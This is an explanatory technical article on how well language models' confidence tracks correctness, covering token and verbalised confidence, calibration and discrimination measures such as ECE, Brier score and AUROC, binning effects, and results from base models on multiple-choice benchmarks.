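# How well language models' confidence tracks correctness: token probabilities and stated confidence on question-answering and classification benchmarks

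## What a language model's confidence is

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers get this number mainly in two ways. They compute it from the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of its answer (token confidence), or they ask the model to write it out, as in "90%" or "very likely" (verbalised confidence).

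Confidence can track correctness in two senses. It is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. It discriminates if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gave 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one would discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because none of its answers at 0.98 would be right. Researchers test both properties on questions with known answers, such as those in BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a description) and TriviaQA (trivia questions with short free answers).

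### How a model turns text into probabilities

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. This score, the logit, can be any real number. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

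$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the text "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A token's probability therefore depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own.

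The model then picks a token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it applies the softmax. In the example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words' probabilities range only from 0.23 to 0.27. A token probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. With sampling, the same model can also answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

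### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in enormous amounts of text, and the penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, so pretraining pushes the model towards calibrated predictions of text. Such predictions can still give false statements high probability, because a popular misconception can be a very likely continuation. A model that has had only pretraining is called a base model.

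Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, by training it further. They first train it on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on preference data, in which people have marked the better of two replies. This last stage trains the model to produce replies that people prefer, rather than to predict text accurately. A base model continues its input, so a researcher writes "Q:", the question and "A:" to make an answer the likely continuation. An instruction-tuned model responds to requests, including a request to state how sure it is.

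### One answer, three numbers

Suppose a model answers "Charles Darwin" to the question "Who wrote the book *The Origin of Species*?" The table shows three confidences for this answer, using invented numbers.

| Score | Text that the model receives | What one reads off | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | The question | Probability of "Charles" (0.70) times probability of "Darwin" after "Charles" (0.98) | 0.69 |
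| P(True) | The question, the proposed answer "Charles Darwin", and the options True and False | Probability of the option "True" | 0.91 |
| Verbalised confidence | The question, with a request for a best guess and the probability that it is correct | The number that the model writes | 0.95 |

The token confidence is the lowest of the three, mostly because the probability is split among different wordings of the right answer. Some of the probability that "Charles" did not get went to "Darwin" without the first name, or to "The", which could begin a full sentence. Those continuations also lead to right answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using the pair "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Other ways of combining the token probabilities give different values. The geometric mean, for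 instance, would be 0.83.

P(True), from the same paper, avoids the problem with wording by asking the model whether an answer is true or false, giving each option a short label, and reading the probability of the label for "True". This is still a token probability, but the token expresses a judgement about the answer.

The 0.95, by contrast, is text the model generated. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that a model stating its confidence outputs a sequence of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%", and no numerical quantity inside the model has to equal 80%. Likewise, the 0.95 need not match the 0.69 or the 0.91. The model assigned a probability to each number it could have written there, and on another run it might have written 0.9.

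A single answer cannot show which of the three is right. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human judgement, gives the example of a person who assigns a statement a probability of 0.7. If the statement turns out to be false, that alone does not discredit the 0.7. But if the person assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with those probabilities.

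### What the confidence is about

All three numbers in the Darwin example concern the same event, which is that this particular answer is correct. Two other events are easy to mistake for it.

A confidence can instead be about the question, expressing how likely the model is to answer it correctly when it samples an answer. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the true value of this quantity the expected accuracy, which is the share of correct answers if one sampled the model on the same question indefinitely. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to predict this value, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They drew 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of correct ones as the target. The value can be high even if the model lacks knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model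 to name a composite number between 1 and 100, which it would get right about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

Confidence can also concern a statement that someone else has supplied. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrate the two formats with absinthe. A person might say what absinthe is and then give the probability that the answer is correct, or might give the probability that "absinthe is a precious stone" is true. The format changes what a number means. Someone who picks the likelier of two options should never report less than 0.5, and 0.5 means a pure guess. On an open question with thousands of possible answers, a well-founded 0.5 reflects considerable knowledge.

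Mixing up these events makes a comparison between confidence scores misleading, because each event has its own correct value. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its samples, a score that is always 0.7 is a perfect forecast of its expected accuracy. The score's squared error against single answers, however, is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. Yang and colleagues prove that the average squared error against single answers exceeds the squared error against expected accuracy by exactly the variance of correctness across the model's samples. Comparing this score with one computed from each individual answer would therefore penalize it for variation it had no information to predict.

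Using the correctness of a single answer in place of a model's expected accuracy can also make forecasts worse. Yang and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of several sampled answers would be right, on 500 competition mathematics problems. They based one forecast on a perfect verdict on a single sampled answer, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. For the open model Qwen3-8B, this forecast's mean squared error rose from 0.05 for one attempt to 0.15 for 64, because a wrong first sample led to a forecast of failure however many attempts followed. Over the same range, the error of a simple predictor they trained on expected accuracy fell from 0.05 to 0.01.

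A confidence score may look better when tested on supplied answers than it would on the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could sort a smaller model's answers into right and wrong more easily than their own, probably because a model's own mistakes are the ones that look plausible to it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) require that the token confidence, the verbalised confidence and the mark for correctness in a comparison all refer to the same answer by the model. To measure the effect of breaking this rule, they computed the token confidence for the reference answer instead of the model's own, under the prompt that had produced the model's answer. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the score fell by 0.458 on average.

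The same label can refer to different measures of confidence. Yang and colleagues use P(True) for a prompt that shows the model only the question and asks whether it can answer correctly, whereas the original P(True) prompt shows a proposed answer. Comparing the two sets of results therefore means comparing forecasts of different events.

### What people use confidence for

Systems most often use confidence by comparing it with a threshold. They answer when confidence is high enough, and otherwise decline or pass the question to a person or a stronger model. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, defines the two quantities that the threshold trades off: coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Dropping the least certain fifth of the answers requires only discrimination, because rescaling the confidence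 values doesn't change their order. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), the largest of three models had a higher calibration error but was still the best at deferring, with an accuracy of 94.7% after its least confident 20% of hard decisions were removed.

Calibration matters when the confidence is used as a probability, such as when a system answers only if its chance of being right is at least 95%, or when a person reads the confidence to decide what to do. Labelled examples can partly substitute for calibration. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes any score, estimates the error rate at each threshold on questions with known answers, and picks a threshold that keeps errors below a target. Such a threshold may fail when the kind of question changes. A system that must choose a model before any answer exists needs a confidence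 based on the question alone.

### From weather forecasts to language models

Meteorologists worked on these problems long before computer scientists did. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, argued that every weather prediction should come with a number. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a squared-error score for rain forecasts, under which forecasters gain nothing by stating a probability they don't believe. He also compared the stated probabilities with how often it rained. In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that most other people were overconfident on most tasks.

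*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small image classifier of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the larger network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. The researchers argued that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training penalty further only by becoming more confident.

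Researchers began studying the calibration of language models in about 2020, and Kadavath and colleagues extended this work from multiple-choice questions to answers that the model writes itself. Many researchers now study the subject, but model developers largely leave it out of their own reports. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include some.

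## Calibration and discrimination, and how each is measured

The measures of calibration and discrimination below use only two numbers for each answer $i$ in a set, its confidence $c_i$ and its correctness $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They therefore apply to token confidence, verbalised confidence or any other score between 0 and 1.

### Calibration and its average error

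As a formula, perfect calibration means that for every value $p$ that the score takes,

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

This is stricter than requiring average confidence to equal overall accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. At a minimum, the forecaster's average probability of rain should match the share of days on which it rained. Dawid requires the two to match separately for each probability the forecaster gives.

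In a finite test, many exact confidence values occur only once or twice. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compute the mean confidence and the accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence, with one point per bin. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

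$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers and $B$ is the number of bins. Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_b$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}_b$. An ECE of 0.1 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

The absolute value does not show the direction of the error, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of commercial models, also reports a signed gap. This is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam uses a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight.

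### Discrimination and the effect of declining to answer

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence $c^+$ than the confidence $c^-$ of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

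AUROC is computed by comparing the confidence of every right answer with that of every wrong answer. A value of 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Halving all the confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged because their order stays the same.

An accuracy-rejection curve shows what the ranking is worth to a system that can decline to answer. It plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system drops the least confident ones. A risk-coverage curve gives the same information the other way up, as the share of errors among the answers kept (selective risk) at each level of coverage. The area under it is the average risk over all levels:

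$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{number of errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}$$

A lower area under the risk-coverage curve is better. Unlike the AUROC, this area depends on the model's overall accuracy, because the curve always ends at the model's total error rate. It also depends on how one breaks ties between answers with equal confidence, which matters for verbalised confidence because models repeat a few round numbers.

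### Ten answers and two scorers

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers, and six are right. Scorer A assigns every answer a confidence of 0.6. Scorer B assigns 0.9 to the six right answers and 0.8 to the four wrong ones.

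| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.38 |
| ECE, if 0.8 and 0.9 share a bin | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.40 | 0.11 |

All of A's answers fall into one bin, where both the mean confidence and the accuracy are 0.6, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Every comparison of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A system using A can only drop answers at random, which leaves the expected risk at 0.4.

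With ten bins, B's two values fall into different bins. The answers at 0.9 are all right, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1. The answers at 0.8 are all wrong, so they differ by 0.8. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.262. In all 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence, so a system that drops the four least confident answers makes no errors.

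If 0.8 and 0.9 share a bin, that bin has a mean confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.6, so B's ECE falls to 0.26 although no confidence has changed. Within the bin, underconfidence on the right answers partly cancels overconfidence on the wrong ones, leaving only B's overall overconfidence, the signed gap. With five bins, 0.8 lies exactly on a boundary, so B's ECE is 0.26 if the program puts boundary values in the upper bin and 0.38 if it puts them in the lower.

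A scores better on ECE and slightly better on the Brier score, but B is far more useful to anyone who has some labelled examples, because replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0 would make it perfect. A gives every answer the same confidence, so no such replacement could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a constant scorer like A to argue that calibration is not a sufficient criterion.

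### The parts of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. If one groups the answers by their exact confidence value, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

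where $c_k$ is the confidence of group $k$, $n_k$ its size, $a_k$ its accuracy and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. The calibration part is a squared relative of the ECE. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall accuracy, so it is high when the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and it is the Brier score of a scorer that always reports that accuracy.

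Both scorers have a base uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A's calibration term and resolution are both 0, so its Brier score is 0.24. B has the highest possible resolution, 0.24, which cancels the base uncertainty and leaves only its calibration term, 0.262. The two Brier scores are therefore nearly equal even though the scorers have opposite faults. A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, while B separates them perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

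### Why honest reporting pays under one measure and not the other

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the chance that an answer is right is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected squared error is

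$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The reported confidence affects only the $(q-p)^2$ term of the average penalty, which is zero when $q = p$. If the chance of being correct is 0.7, reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the average penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining is also strictly proper.

ECE has no such guarantee. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ECE penalises a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities. In it, 100 events have true probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. An exact forecaster reports these values, and a lazy forecaster reports 0.5 every time. If each distinct value gets its own bin, the exact forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.33, because each bin holds one event, whose observed frequency can only be 0 or 1. The lazy forecaster's is about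 0.03. With ten bins, the exact forecaster's expected ECE falls to about 0.10, which is still three times as high as the lazy forecaster's. The Brier score ranks the two correctly, at about 0.17 for the exact forecaster and 0.25 for the lazy one.

Forecasters who make predictions one after another can lower their measured calibration error by misreporting, as *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to each of 100 coin tosses, and 55 come up heads. The forecaster then also gives 0.5 to ten events that are certain not to happen. Exactly 55 of the 110 events given 0.5 have now occurred, so the calibration error is zero. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) proves that the gain from misreporting can be large by constructing sequences of any length on which an honest forecaster has an average error of at least 1/12 and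 a dishonest one has zero.

The Brier score cannot simply replace ECE, because it does not isolate calibration. Scorer A is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.24. Lu and colleagues instead square the total error in each bin:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in b}(c_i - y_i)\Bigr)^2$$

They prove that, if the bins are formed without using the outcomes, its expected value is a penalty for departing from the true probabilities plus a noise term that the reports don't affect. Honest reports therefore minimise the expected value. With fixed bins, the exact and the lazy forecaster score almost the same, as they should on a measure of calibration alone, because both are calibrated or very nearly so.

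Researchers choose methods by their scores, so selecting for low ECE can lead them to a method close to scorer A. This can happen even though language models' confidence is not usually tailored to the metric.

### Models that are always wrong or always right

Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error does not measure how often a model makes things up. A model that is always wrong and gives every answer 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, while a model that is always right and gives the same confidence has a calibration error of 100%. The Brier score has the same limitation, since it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The AUROC is undefined for both because it needs at least one right and one wrong answer to compare.

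These results are correct as measurements of confidence, since "0%" beside a wrong answer gives the reader accurate information. The cases only show that reports of a confidence measure should also include the model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues add that a system should often withhold answers in which it has very low confidence, because some users ignore warnings.

They propose to test that behaviour directly. The instructions for each question would name a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, or 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. The expected score for answering is therefore positive exactly when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Repeating the test at several thresholds checks whether a model acts on calibrated confidence, without asking it to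 state a number.

### Calibrated overall but not within groups

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer in two equally large groups of questions, and its accuracy is 90% in the first group and 50% in the second. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is 0, even though the model is underconfident by 20 points in the first group and overconfident by 20 points in the second. A person who asks only questions of the harder kind would see 70% confidence on answers that are right half the time.

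Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give a similar example, with 80% confidence and group accuracies of 65% and 95%. They propose a stricter definition, under which the share of right answers at confidence $p$ must equal $p$ within each group:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p,\ \text{group} = g) = p$$

To form groups without labelling topics by hand, they use a small language model to turn each question-answer pair into a list of 768 numbers. They then repeatedly split the pairs by these numbers, so that similar pairs end up together. More splits give more uniform groups but leave fewer answers in each, which makes each group's accuracy harder to estimate.

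Miscalibration within groups is closely connected to discrimination. If the model in the 70% example reported 90% for the easy group and 50% for the hard one, its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.74 and its Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, while its overall calibration would stay perfect. The original scores lacked resolution, which ECE does not measure.

However, a subset is a fair test of calibration only if a user could identify it before knowing whether the answers are right, such as questions on one topic. Matta and colleagues point out that a calibrated score becomes miscalibrated if one looks only at the wrong answers. This happens to any score that gives some wrong answers a confidence above zero, because the subset was chosen by outcome.

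### Bins, smoothing and small test sets

The binned ECE is an estimate of the true calibration error. It can be too low when bins are wide, because errors within a bin can cancel, as they did for scorer B. Narrower bins reduce this problem but hold fewer answers, so their accuracies are noisier. This can make the estimate too high, because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, and noise in either direction counts as error. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.8, the expected absolute gap in that bin is still about 0.07.

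Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated confidences that resembled those of a real image classifier and drew the outcomes so that calibration was perfect. Across a million simulated tests, each with 200 answers and 15 equal-width bins, the ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and the best number of bins grew with the size of the test set. Resampling the data can show how much an ECE varies, but it does not reveal this bias.

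Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Roelofs and colleagues also recommend two estimators. One estimates the noise in each bin and subtracts it, and the other uses as many equal-count bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. The choice of estimator affected which of three recalibration methods appeared to work best on ten image classifiers. The standard ECE gave the same best method as a fitted reference curve for three classifiers, and the rising-accuracy estimator did so for seven.

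For language models the choice of bins can matter even more, because their stated confidences cluster at a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of the confidences that six models stated on a scale from 0 to 100. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the same answers and confidences gave an ECE of 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.102 with 20 equal-width bins, and 0.051 with 10 equal-count bins. Equal-count bins don't fully solve the problem, because a value that makes up 40% of the answers has to be spread over several bins. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two published ECEs may therefore be due entirely to binning.

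Smoothed estimators avoid bin boundaries by averaging each answer's error with those of answers at nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight. Suppose scorer A reported 0.601 for right answers and 0.599 for wrong ones, instead of 0.6 for every answer. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.6 would separate the two values and the ECE would jump from 0 to 0.48, while a smoothed estimate would barely move. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) measures miscalibration by how far the confidences would have to shift to become perfectly calibrated, which in this case is only 0.001. It proves that the ECE, computed without bins, is never smaller than this distance, and argues that it can be far larger. But the same tiny change would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 1, so differences in confidence that barely affect a smoothed estimate may be all that lets a score rank right answers above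 wrong ones.

Researchers can report the uncertainty of a calibration error estimate, whichever estimator they use. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a confidence interval for the squared form of the error.

### Scoring the top answer or every option

On a multiple-choice question, a model can assign a probability to each option, but most studies score only the highest one. Suppose the second of four options is correct. One model gives the options probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and another gives 0.6 to the first and about 0.13 to each of the others. Both have a squared error of 0.36 on their top answer. Brier's original formula sums the squared errors over all the options, which gives 0.72 for the first model, because it gave the correct option 0.4, and about 1.15 for the second. This sum can range from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from the two versions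 are not comparable.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 11 models to state a probability for every option and took the option with the highest probability as the answer. This shows whether a model split its probability between two options or spread it evenly across all of them, but it requires more elaborate prompts and has no direct equivalent for open-ended questions.

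Lu and colleagues object to scoring only the top answer because a forecaster can change which option is on top, and so change the event being scored. They show that even their squared error then fails to reward honest forecasts, and they fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. In their tests on image classifiers, the classifiers' ranking on the usual top-answer error reversed between 5 and 2,000 bins. Their ranking on the squared error, computed for each category separately and averaged, stayed stable. For multiple-choice questions the categories would be the letters A to D, whose meaning changes from one question to the next, so this average would mostly test whether a model favours certain letters.

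### Comparing methods and models

Several recent papers warn against ranking methods by ECE alone. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that some methods reached a low ECE by dividing the model's scores by a high temperature, mostly between 5 and 10, which lowered confidence on all questions and brought it closer to average accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run in which the ECE of Qwen3-8B fell but its AUROC did not improve, even though the training reward included the Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which makes honest reports optimal but doesn't guarantee that training will produce them.

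The best method for calibration can also differ from the best method for discrimination. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared more than ten methods on six model families and six datasets. Methods that read the model's text with a separate language encoder had the highest AUROC, while a different group of methods had the best calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE, Brier score and AUROC together. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends matching the measures, so that a Brier score is reported with squared calibration error, which is one of its components.

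Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. This objection matters little when a system only sorts answers by confidence.

ECE depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models. Two models that always state 100% confidence have ECEs of 0.4 and 0.2 if their accuracies are 60% and 80%. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, where larger advantages in accuracy went with larger reductions in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). They propose three controls: keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, reweighting the stronger model's answers until its accuracy equals the weaker model's, and having both models rate the same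 pool of answers. Under these controls, the model that had looked better calibrated became the worse one in 265 cases.

Some of these reversals may not be corrections, because reweighting by outcome can make a calibrated model look bad. Suppose a strong model's confidence is always 80% and its accuracy is 80%, while a weak model's confidence is always 70% and its accuracy is 60%. The strong model has an ECE of 0 and the weak one 0.1. After reweighting to 60% accuracy, the strong model's ECE rises to 0.2, which is worse than that of the weak model, even though the weak model is the one that is really overconfident. Having both models rate the same answers avoids this problem, but the test then no longer measures only each model's confidence in its own answers.

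## Confidence read from token probabilities

Token confidence can be computed in several ways. Some scores use only the probability of one option letter, some combine the probabilities of every token in a long answer, and others require asking the model a second question.

### Scores for multiple-choice answers

If a prompt labels the options (A), (B), (C) and (D), the model can answer with one letter, so a single token carries the whole answer. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely token at that point:

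$$c_{\max} = \max_k\, p_k$$

Some of the probability goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. Researchers can exclude these by renormalising over the options. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, give the formula as a softmax restricted to the set of options $\mathcal{A}$:

$$c(a_i) = \frac{e^{z_{a_i}/t}}{\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} e^{z_a/t}}$$

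Here $z_{a_i}$ is the logit of option $a_i$ and $t$ is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the score is the letter's probability divided by the total probability of all the letters. Renormalising can hide a badly chosen prompt. If the letters have a total probability of only 0.05 and B has a probability of 0.045, B's score is 0.9 even though the model would almost certainly have written something else.

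Two further scores take the rejected options into account. The margin is the gap between the top two options. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and one minus the normalised entropy gives a confidence between 0 and 1. With $M$ options,

$$c_{\text{margin}} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \qquad\qquad c_{\text{entropy}} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i}{\log M}$$

The margin and the entropy can rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 on one question, and 0.5, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17 on another. The top probability is the same on both, but from the first question to the second the margin rises from 0 to 0.33 while the entropy score falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

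### Scores for answers of several tokens

For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of three tokens scores 0.86 and one of 20 tokens scores 0.36. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the $n$th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

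$$c_{\text{geo}} = P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$$

Some researchers use the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities instead of the geometric mean, as it is less affected by a single unlikely token. For probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.66 and the geometric mean is 0.21.

The table applies these formulas to the question "What is the deepest lake in the world?", using invented probabilities. In the multiple-choice version, Lake Baikal is option B. The letters have probabilities of 0.08 (A), 0.60 (B), 0.20 (C) and 0.02 (D), and other tokens share the remaining 0.10. In the open version, the model writes "Lake Baikal" as three tokens, "Lake" (0.50), "Baik" (0.90) and "al" (1.00).

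| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Probability of "B" | 0.60 |
| Renormalised option probability | 0.60 / 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Margin | 0.67 − 0.22 | 0.44 |
| One minus normalised entropy | 1 − 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Sequence probability | 0.50 × 0.90 × 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Arithmetic mean | (0.50 + 0.90 + 1.00) / 3 | 0.80 |

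These values can't all match the same accuracy. A margin of 0.44 does not mean that 44% of such answers are right, and an average token probability has no built-in connection to accuracy either. Such scores can still rank answers well by how likely they are to be right, and labelled examples can be used to rescale the scores to match accuracy.

### Why token probability differs from belief

Token probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, so even perfect ones can differ from the chance that an answer is true.

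When a model can word the same answer in several ways, as in the Darwin example, the answer's probability is split among the wordings, and the score for any one of them can leave out most of the model's certainty. In the lake example, the model might start with "Baik" instead of "Lake" with a probability of 0.40 and then always complete the name. "Lake Baikal" would have a sequence probability of 0.45 and "Baikal" one of 0.40, so the model would name the right lake 85% of the time, but neither wording would score above 0.45. Lettered options avoid this problem because the prompt fixes the wordings.

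Length normalisation removes the penalty for long answers but makes the score depend arbitrarily on easy tokens. If the vocabulary contained "Baikal" as one token with a probability of 0.90, the geometric mean would be 0.67 instead of 0.77. The third token was certain once "Baik" had appeared, so it raised the average without adding evidence about which lake was the right answer.

Models also give high probabilities to popular misconceptions, such as "arthritis" after "Cracking your knuckles gives you". If a model has already made an error in a calculation, the wrong total may be the most likely continuation. Every token probability depends on the text placed before the answer, called the scoring context.

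### Calibration of base models on lettered options

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic conducted the founding study of how well these probabilities match correctness in large base models. They tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model was trained on 850 billion tokens.

They first used multiple-choice questions with lettered options from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks; the academic test MMLU; the logic test LogiQA; and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The largest models' option probabilities were well calibrated, even on LogiQA, which was hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it also improved when the prompt contained five solved examples. Across the BIG-bench tasks, however, the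 52-billion-parameter model's accuracy had no visible relation to its calibration, so easy questions alone did not explain the good calibration.

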